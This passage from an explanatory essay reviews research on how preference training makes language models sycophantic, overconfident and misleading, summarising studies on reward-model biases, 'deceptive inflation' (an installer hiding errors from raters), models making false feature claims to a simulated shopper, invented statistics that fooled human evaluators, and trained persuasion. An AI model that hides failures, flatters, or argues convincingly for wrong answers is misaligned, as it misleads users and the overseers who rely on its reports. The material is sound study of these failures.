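The usual reward model assumes that the chance of raters choosing answer y over answer y′ depends on the difference between their rewards:

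P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

The one-unit bonus in the example therefore corresponds to raters choosing the certain-sounding answer 73% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. A much weaker bias can have the same effect if training is stronger. If raters choose that answer 55% of the time, the bonus is only 0.2 units, but at β = 5 the share of certain-sounding answers still reaches 54%.

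Strong preferences count for more than mild ones in this model. Suppose raters compare answers that agree with a mistaken user with answers that correct the mistake. In nine comparisons out of ten, they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. In the tenth, the correction is excellent and they choose it 99% of the time. The learned reward then slightly favours corrections on average, even though raters tend to prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons.

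In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for such biases in 15,000 comparisons from real training data that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of their choices. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and being truthful also helped.

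The same researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, perhaps largely because the correction gave no detail. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

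These crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconception, and they weren't allowed to look anything up, so their errors are better evidence that the answers were persuasive than that people like being flattered. Sharma and colleagues also made the test deliberately hard by picking each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, so its percentages don't show how often ordinary training data rewards a falsehood.

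*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer and broader study, found a weaker and less consistent bias toward agreement. It used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered choices from people in five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and the assistant should have agreed.

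When users made mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset, while in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points against agreement. The datasets differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so it's hard to know which of these matters most. But the spread is evidence against the idea that people simply like to be agreed with and that any preference data will teach a model to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained on many harmless-looking cases, where the user is right, may learn to favour agreement in general.

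AI raters can introduce the bias too. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the scores of an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had selected values that seemed likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

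For confident wording, the evidence from reward models is more consistent. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same answer and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher reward, even when the answer was poor. Better content can't explain this, because the copies differed only in the score. Leng and colleagues then adjusted a reward model to favour high confidence only on good answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, an assistant trained with the adjusted model had a calibration error about 6 points lower than one trained in the standard way, with no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that the reward contributed to the poor calibration.

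More recent reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of a public ranking. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model had judged correctly without it, the models favored the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

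Some of these faults are easier to fix than others. Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty for hedging with a simple change to the models' internal activity. Using the same method to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. Corrections can also overshoot. The oldest of the five models favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, gave long answers lower scores even when they were correct. The biases also overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a model to exploit either a bias towards length or one towards agreement increased both length and agreement.

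A biased reward model does not necessarily produce an equally biased assistant. The assistant's bias also depends on β, which sets how strongly training keeps the assistant close to the starting model, and on how much the starting model's answers vary. Fein and colleagues did not train assistants to test this. Sharma and colleagues found that optimising for the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

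### When raters see only part of what happened

Even raters who don't favour confident or agreeable answers can reward the wrong thing if they can't see everything the assistant did. For example, someone who gives a thumbs-up to a summary of a web page may never have opened the page. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when developers train on such ratings as if the raters had seen everything, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Training then maximises how good the assistant's behaviour looks, given what raters see and what they assume about the rest.

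Their main example is an assistant that installs software and leaves a log for the rater to read. It can run the installation normally, run it with error messages switched off, or skip it. The following numbers are invented for illustration. The installation works half the time, and a success appears in the log and is worth 3. A failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because the user will lose time tracking it down. Skipping the installation is worth 0 and, like a hidden failure, leaves no entry in the log. Raters who find no entry think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the step, so they value a missing entry at −0.4.

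| | True average value | Average value to raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Install, show errors** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Install, hide errors** | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| **Skip** | 0 | −0.4 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors, which halves the true value and makes raters overestimate it by 0.8. If raters put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, training would favour showing errors instead.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best behaviour, the trained behaviour looks better to raters and leads them to overestimate it more. The assistant needn't intend to deceive, so this is a form of appearance optimization. Lang and colleagues also describe a second failure, overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. It might, for instance, fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that a step succeeded. They prove that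 training must produce at least one of these failures when what raters see is determined entirely by what happened and the behaviour that looks best is not the best. Only deceptive inflation makes raters overrate the help, while overjustification makes the help worse but reduces how much raters underrate it.

The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how often the assistant hides errors and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, because they would then lower their ratings by the right amount when they saw no errors. Developers could instead design the training method to account for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. Standard training missed the best behaviour in all four, and the modified training found it in three, once by luck. But the method requires developers to know what raters assume about the things they can't see, and in some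 cases even that isn't enough to work out what the raters value.

### Highly rated answers are partly lucky

An answer can also get an inflated rating when raters are unbiased and nothing about the answer is persuasive. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each rating adds a random error, also with a variance of 1, so half the variation in ratings is noise. Someone then picks the highest-rated of four answers. The highest of four draws from a standard bell curve averages about 1.03, and the ratings are √2 times as spread out as that curve:

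expected rating of the winner = 1.03 × √2 ≈ 1.46

expected quality of the winner = 1.46 / 2 ≈ 0.73

Even if the errors in four answers' ratings average zero, the highest-rated answer was probably rated too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decisions of all kinds, where the chosen option tends to disappoint even if every estimate was unbiased. A user who asks for four drafts and keeps the favourite will tend to overrate it for the same reason, unless they allow for luck.

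The effect can be large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a set of test questions. The final score was higher than accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The questions had known answers, so the excess didn't come from persuading a rater.

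Independent, bell-shaped noise makes the winning answer look better than it is, but picking from sixteen answers instead of four would still raise the winner's expected quality from 0.73 to 1.25. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this point to interpret experiments in which true quality rose with the reward model's score and then fell. Noise of this kind can't produce that fall, so the errors must have had some other form.

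Researchers can separate luck from persuasion by collecting fresh ratings. In the four-answer example, new raters with independent errors would give the winner 0.73 on average, which matches its true quality. If half of the error variance instead comes from a taste that all raters share, such as a liking for confident wording, the winner's first rating still averages 1.46, but new raters give it 1.09. The drop of about 0.36 was due to luck. The new raters still overrate the answer by another 0.36, and collecting more ratings would not reveal this because every rater shares the taste that helped the answer win.

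## What changes between a base model and its tuned version?

The covariance theorem implies that preference training makes any trait that correlates with high ratings more common, but only measurement can show which traits those are. Researchers can ask a base model and its tuned version the same questions, because several developers publish both. Most such studies examine only the models, without asking people to read the answers and decide whether to trust them.

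### Traps in the comparison

The two models normally need different prompts. For a base model, researchers write out a question and end the text with "Answer:", or show a few solved examples first. For a tuned model, they use a chat template, which marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. If each model gets the format that suits it, a difference in their results could come from the training or the prompt.

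*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 30 models answered questions and scored their own confidence from 0 to 10. Calibration error was measured by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. A group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, for example, has a gap of 20 points. The calibration error was 28.7 points for the tuned models and 19.1 for the base models. But the base models were shown two solved examples of how to report confidence, while the tuned models were given only a written instruction. These examples may explain part of the difference, because the study also found that the choice of example scores affected both the models' accuracy and how well their stated confidence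 tracked their internal probabilities.

Tuned models are also usually more accurate, which limits how overconfident they can be. If a model gets 95% of a test right, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 points, but if it gets 50% right, the gap can reach 50 points. Better accuracy can therefore hide a stronger tendency to claim certainty. Accuracy also complicates tests of sycophancy, which often measure whether a model gives up a right answer under pressure. A more accurate model starts with more right answers, so it is tested on more questions, and the extra ones may be those it only just gets right.

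Tuning has several stages, and researchers can't tell which stage caused a change by comparing only the base model with the finished product. They need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

### More accurate but less well calibrated

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, dealt with the prompt problem by testing each tuned model twice, once in the plain format they used for the base model and once in its chat template. They studied six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and a model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that option's letter. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

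| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model, plain format** | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| **Tuned model, plain format** | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| **Tuned model, chat template** | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1. The chat template added only 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of calibration error, so the prompt format explains little of the increase in error. In the plain format, tuning added about 2 points of error to the larger Llama model and 32 to the smaller Gemma, and error rose more in the smaller model in all three families.

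Users never see these probabilities, so the researchers also prompted the models to give their confidence in each of the four options separately. When the models answered with a percentage, the average calibration error was 39 points for base models, 55 for tuned models in the plain format and 61 in the chat template. These figures are high partly because three of the four options are always wrong. A model that gave 90% for every option would have an error of 65 points. Still, the results show that the percentages base models write are already too high, even though their internal probabilities are well calibrated, and that tuning makes this worse.

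Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then presented tuned models with identical answers, either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models reported more confidence in the answers that appeared to be their own, by an average of 15.8 to 26.8 points depending on how the researchers measured confidence. A model's confidence in the four options should total 100%, but it totalled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be its own and 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

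This is the opposite of flattery, which would make a model more confident in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. When models rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", moving the answer into the user's message cut the calibration error from 50 points to 24, below the base models' 34. A person who asks an assistant how sure it is of what it just said will therefore probably get an overconfident reply. But the researchers ran this test only on tuned models, so it can't show that tuning created the bias.

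The experiment also does not separate the stages of tuning. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, even when the answers were poor, which points to preference training as a cause. Earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise, instead found that the main causes were instruction tuning and synthetic data.

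### How a firm answer can hide a strong influence

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages to look for the origin of sycophancy. A lineage is a base model and the versions that developers trained from it. In one test, they took multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B".

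Whether the model changes its answer depends on how firmly it held that answer and how strongly the suggestion moves it. Yao and colleagues call the first quantity the gap. It is the natural logarithm of the odds of the model's own answer against the suggested one. The push is the part of the gap that the suggestion removes:

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer, so the suggestion must shift the odds by at least the original gap. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model gives 50% probability to the right answer and 25% to option B, while its tuned version gives them 96% and 1%. If suggesting B divides the odds of the right answer over B by 8 in the base model and by 16 in the tuned one, the base model flips to B, but the tuned model still favors the right answer by 6 to 1.

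| | Odds before | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Odds after | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 2.08 | −1.39 | 1 to 4 | Yes |
| **Tuned model** | 96 to 1 | 4.56 | 2.77 | 1.79 | 6 to 1 | No |

The suggestion influenced the tuned model more, but only the base model changed its answer. A researcher who counted changed answers would conclude that tuning had made the model less sycophantic.

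Tuning had a similar effect on the real models. It made the typical lead of a model's top answer over the runner-up two to twenty times as large, depending on the lineage and the questions, while accuracy changed much less. When the suggestion was part of the question, the tuned models flipped less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct, so a low flip rate isn't always a good sign.

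### Deference before tuning, surrender after it

Yao and colleagues tested whose opinions influence models by attributing the suggestion to different people, including the user, a professor, and a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The professor already influenced base models more than the unreliable stranger did. The researchers compared ten pairs of suggestions in every lineage, on four sets of questions, to see which of each pair had the larger effect. The result was the same for the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases. Preference training can't be the origin of this ranking, because it is already present in base models.

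Tuning strengthened an existing deference in some lineages and left it largely unchanged in others. Much of the push towards an option came from simply naming it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which recommends nothing, had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Beyond this naming effect, the professor's or the user's opinion multiplied the odds in favour of B by only about 2.7 in base models, but by about 7 to 55 in the tuned versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1 stayed close to their base.

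The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. The objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", gave no reason and named no alternative. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions that each model got right into five groups by the firmness of its answer, from the smallest gap to the largest. Base models gave up no more than 20% of their right answers in most groups, and almost none in the firmest group. Every tuned checkpoint gave up right answers more often than its base model did at the same firmness. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm right answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. One of the four base models, OLMo-2, stopped answering with a letter after the objection, so the evidence about base models comes from the other three.

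Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. Tuned checkpoints gave up between 12% and 52% of their right answers when "I think the answer is B" was part of the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply. Some base models also changed their answers after the reply, and Llama 3.1's did so on about half of the questions. But the result depended on how developers had tuned the model. The tuned Qwen2.5 kept about three quarters of its firmest answers, more than its base model did.

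The checkpoints also suggest that imitating example answers can be enough to teach a model to give in, without any ratings, and that preference training can then strengthen or weaken the habit. In the Tülu-3 lineage, the model was most likely to give up its answer to a bare objection right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made this less common. In OLMo-2, this became more common at every stage.

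These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yao and colleagues point out that Perez and colleagues (2022) and Wei and colleagues (2023) tested agreement with an opinion in the prompt, and found it in base models. Hong and colleagues (2025) tested resistance to pushback in conversation, and found that tuning weakened that resistance. These are different behaviours, though both were reported as "sycophancy". Counting changed answers added to the confusion, because a firmer model changes its answer less often under the same influence.

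The chat template doesn't explain the findings. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint with and without it, and it neither created nor removed the behaviour. A more serious limit is that the models answered without reasoning first, and the study recorded only the letter they chose. Most of the models were also small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, though versions with up to 72 billion gave similar results for the gap and the push.

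### Is the base model really untouched?

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that giving way begins with tuning. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 model lineages. They used short moral stories, such as one whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, and then had the user disagree. They also ran each story with a neutral remark in place of the disagreement.

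The neutral remark was an important control because it kept instability from being mistaken for sycophancy. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B reversed the planted verdict 46% of the time after this remark, even though the remark applied no pressure.

After subtracting the effect of a neutral remark, Huang and Cai found that the base models in most lineages already gave way to users. An opposing opinion made both base and released models more likely to reverse their answers. The typical difference between the two was 11 percentage points, with some lineages giving way more after tuning and others less.

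The conflict comes partly from how the studies were designed. Yao and colleagues counted only right answers the model chose itself. The model might never have given a planted verdict itself, so abandoning one can be a correction. Huang and Cai's main figures also concern a user who states an opposing view, and such a user also swayed some of the base models that Yao and colleagues tested.

The history of OLMo-3 7B suggests a further reason. Its developers added data containing instructions partway through training, before the stage they call tuning. Within 2,000 training steps, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 points to 59. Bare challenges such as "Are you sure?" still had no effect then, but 2,000 steps later their effect had reached 17 points. A base model released after this stage has already been trained on instructions, so comparing it with its tuned version would wrongly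 attribute the effects of that training to ordinary text.

Instruction data can't be the full explanation, though. Apertus v1 8B also had instruction-style sources in its pretraining data, yet the effect of an opposing opinion stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 points to 27. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded to opposing opinions from its first released checkpoint. Several things change at once between checkpoints, including the data and the length of training, so comparing them shows when a change happened more reliably than why.

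Tuning had a clearer influence on which stories made a model give way. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict how strongly the released Tülu-3 8B would respond to an opposing opinion on each story, after accounting for its behaviour without pressure. The base model's responses reduced the remaining prediction error by 3%, compared with 44% for the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and 85% for the one after preference training. The best predictor among models that other developers had tuned from the same base reduced it by only 19%.

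In the peanut story, two models tuned from the same base responded very differently to a user's disagreement. When the user disagreed, the chance that Hermes-3 would reverse its verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the chance for Meta's own tuned model rose from 49% to 60%. Two assistants with the same average score could therefore fail different users on different questions, and a short test might detect only one assistant's failures.

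### Training a model to satisfy a simulated shopper

A model can mislead without sounding certain or agreeing with the user. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth, and distinguish four kinds. Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases". Paltering is misleading someone with true statements, such as by praising a fund's past returns while omitting its risks. Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

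The study compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF. The models already replied like polite assistants, so the comparison shows the effect of an extra round of preference training rather than the whole process from base model to product. In the training task, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant can see the specifications.

After RLHF, the assistant based on Llama-3-8B made far more false promises. The share of replies claiming that a product had a feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked it, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the specifications did not mention it. In one example, a shopper needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The original model correctly named the cheapest one that had it. The trained model recommended a cheaper one whose filter type was unknown, saying it "may meet your requirement".

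During the same training, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Paltering increased by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. These four increases were much smaller outside the shopping setting, at 7.9% to 9.9% on a broader test covering 100 kinds of assistant and 4.1% to 9.8% on political questions.

Liang and colleagues used a multiple-choice question to estimate the probability the model assigned to a product having the feature. After RLHF, the model's claims to shoppers followed those estimates less closely. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it.

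This RLHF used no human feedback. The trained models came from an earlier experiment, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and supplied the preferences for training. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the misleading language, and people only checked its labels. In the first check, 1,200 people judged replies for themselves. They agreed with one another little more than chance, although the AI judge matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases. In the second, 300 people agreed with the judge far more often, but they had read its reasoning first.

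The satisfaction that rose was therefore simulated. The rise shows what preference training can do when the rater has no way to check the assistant's claims, as in the installation example from Lang and colleagues, but not how many real shoppers would believe those claims. The *RLHS* experiment also included a trial with 200 people, whose average rating of the RLHF assistant fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 after buyers learned whether their purchase met their needs. But Liang and colleagues did not give those people the model from before RLHF, so the trial can't show how much of that disappointment the training added.

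### From a trait to a mistaken user

If a trait is rare in one checkpoint and common in the next on the same prompts, that is good evidence that the training between them produced it. The comparison doesn't show whether the trait affects the helpfulness gap, because the gap depends on how people judge the answers. For example, poor calibration in a model's internal probabilities can mislead people only if it affects the text they read.

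Even a visible fault can either widen or narrow a user's helpfulness gap. Suppose that two people object to a right answer and the assistant gives in to both in the same way. The first person believed the objection and leaves more certain of a mistake and pleased with the help, so the gap grows. The second was only testing the assistant, sees it abandon a right answer for no reason, and trusts it less from then on, which shrinks the gap. To learn which reaction is more common, researchers have to show the answers to people and record what they believe.

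## Do people judge answers less accurately after a model is trained on approval?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that models gave before and after preference training. The models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of preference training. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues used another model as the customer instead of a person.

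### Before and after preference training

One task was reading comprehension. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than most people can read in the three minutes Wen and colleagues allowed. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model chose one and argued for it. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

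Wen and colleagues trained the reading model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in two separate runs. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had no large collection of people's verdicts on programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

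Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers about a passage they could consult, and ten students who knew Python judged programs. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from before or after the training, or saw the same question twice. Evaluators rated their confidence that each answer was right in steps of 25 percentage points, and a rating above 50% counted as accepting the answer.

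| | Answers accepted | Wrong verdicts | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, reward from verdicts** | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena** | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programming, reward from two easy tests** | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, but people accepted more of their answers and made more mistakes in judging them. The paper's summary says false acceptance rose by "24.1%" for reading and "18.3%" for programming. These are percentage points, and the relative increases were 59% and 62%. In the first reading run, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

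In the Chatbot Arena run, accuracy fell by 1.8 points while acceptance rose by 9.4. The helpfulness gap, measured here as the share of answers people accepted minus the share that were right, therefore widened by 11.2 points. The same figures reveal which answers benefited. A verdict is wrong when someone accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, so the changes in acceptance, wrong verdicts and accuracy determine how many more wrong answers people accepted per hundred:

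extra wrong answers accepted = (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3

Almost all of the 9.4 extra acceptances were of wrong answers. If people had simply become more trusting in general, they would have accepted more right answers too, but they accepted almost no more of them. Assuming accuracy in the programming task didn't change, the same calculation gives about 14 more wrong programs accepted per hundred, and no more right ones.

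Training might have changed the mix of errors rather than made any given error more convincing. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This mostly rules out that explanation in the reading task, because each question had only one wrong option, so the model picked the same wrong answer both times and only its argument differed.

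Training improved the model's arguments in ways unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, but afterwards it kept to one side. It invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the evidence it invented after training more convincing. In one case, it backed a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

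The mix of errors is a bigger concern in programming, because two wrong programs can fail in different ways. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the earlier model's typically failed the first. Training may simply have removed the easiest bugs to find, and it didn't always improve the program. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. Its code was also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more nested loops, so the evaluator had to rely on those tests they had written.

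Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first reading run, 76% in the second and 90% in programming, so the average increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

To isolate the effect of optimizing for appearance, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the original rewards. In the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the reward did not depend on the explanations and so training did not favor convincing ones. The original rewards therefore seem to have caused most of the rise in false acceptance, rather than the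 extra training itself.

### What the model and its judge could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports two serious problems with the reading experiment, found by reviewing its code. One is that the reward models were not given the passage. They received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they had little basis for scoring the argument except how plausible it sounded.

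The assistant was also at a disadvantage during training, because it saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set no longer contained enough information to settle the question. An assistant with so little text can rarely work out the right answer, so the easiest way for it to earn more reward is to argue better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

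They then fixed the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the assistant, which meant replacing Llama 2, which couldn't process such long texts, with Llama 3.1. They also had the assistant reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training raised accuracy to about 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

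A further run kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text explains most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done with the original code. The original pattern therefore also depended on the older model or its instructions, and Chandna and colleagues didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

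The repair covered only one of the three training runs and involved no human evaluators, so we don't know the false acceptance rate of the repaired model. A more accurate model can still make convincing mistakes. If half of an assistant's answers are wrong and people accept 70% of the wrong ones, they accept 35 wrong answers per hundred. If only 28% are wrong and the errors are just as convincing, they accept about 20. That is a large benefit to users, even though they still miss the same share of the errors.

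The programming experiment had milder faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model and say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

In a reply published with the critique, members of the original team say they deliberately made the supervision flawed. They consider the effect on human evaluators unintended because they never told the model to mislead anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They used a reward model without access to the passage to represent a person with no time to read a long article. They add that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length texts.

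This is a reasonable but imperfect defence of the reward model. People do rate summaries of documents they haven't opened, and Lang and colleagues analysed that situation. But the human evaluators in this experiment could search the passage for three minutes, while the reward model couldn't see it. The defence is less convincing about the text the assistant was missing. Supervision can be poor even when the assistant has the information it needs, and a developer who noticed that most of the training questions were unanswerable would normally fix them.

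The critique doesn't invalidate the human judgements. People who didn't know which version they were reading accepted the same wrong answers more often when the trained model argued for them, and the reward model had never been shown those people's verdicts. The experiment shows that a model can learn from an automated judge to write arguments that also fool humans. But the reading results come from training in which the assistant usually couldn't determine the answer and the judge couldn't check it. Real assistants do get such questions, but they also get many that they can answer, and on those, rewarding approval may improve accuracy as well. The 24-point figure is therefore a poor estimate for commercial assistants. The programming result is more reliable, although its reward came from two easy tests that imitated how people check code, not directly from human approval.

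### Training aimed at persuasion

The models in that study became persuasive as a side effect, whereas Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, deliberately trained models to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared ratings after the conversations with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

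The most effective training method was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes at least 12 drafts of each reply and a reward model picks the best. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. On two open Llama models, the method added 2.3 points to an average shift of 7.3, an increase of about a third, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The "as much as 51%" increase in persuasiveness quoted in the paper's summary is the largest gain from training, not a typical one.

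On commercial models, the same method added only 0.6 points to a shift of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from. That fits the covariance formula, since selection can't make a trait more common when all the drafts already share it.

The persuasive replies contained more checkable claims. Each additional claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and selection by the reward model increased the number of claims. False claims do not seem to have been persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that rewarding persuasion favours replies with many claims, and that a model gets a larger share of its claims wrong when it makes more of them.

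This experiment measured changes of opinion on contested questions, most of which have no agreed right answer, so it can't show whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reward model also didn't predict approval, since people can change their minds without liking the conversation. The experiment shows how much selection can achieve when the goal is persuasion, which is not the goal of ordinary preference training.

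One comparison in the study comes closer to testing ordinary training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers had not trained either version and estimated that they were the same size, so OpenAI's training had probably made the model more persuasive and less accurate, at least when it was told to persuade. But OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed, so it's impossible to tell whether users' or annotators' ratings were responsible.

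### Imitation or preference training?

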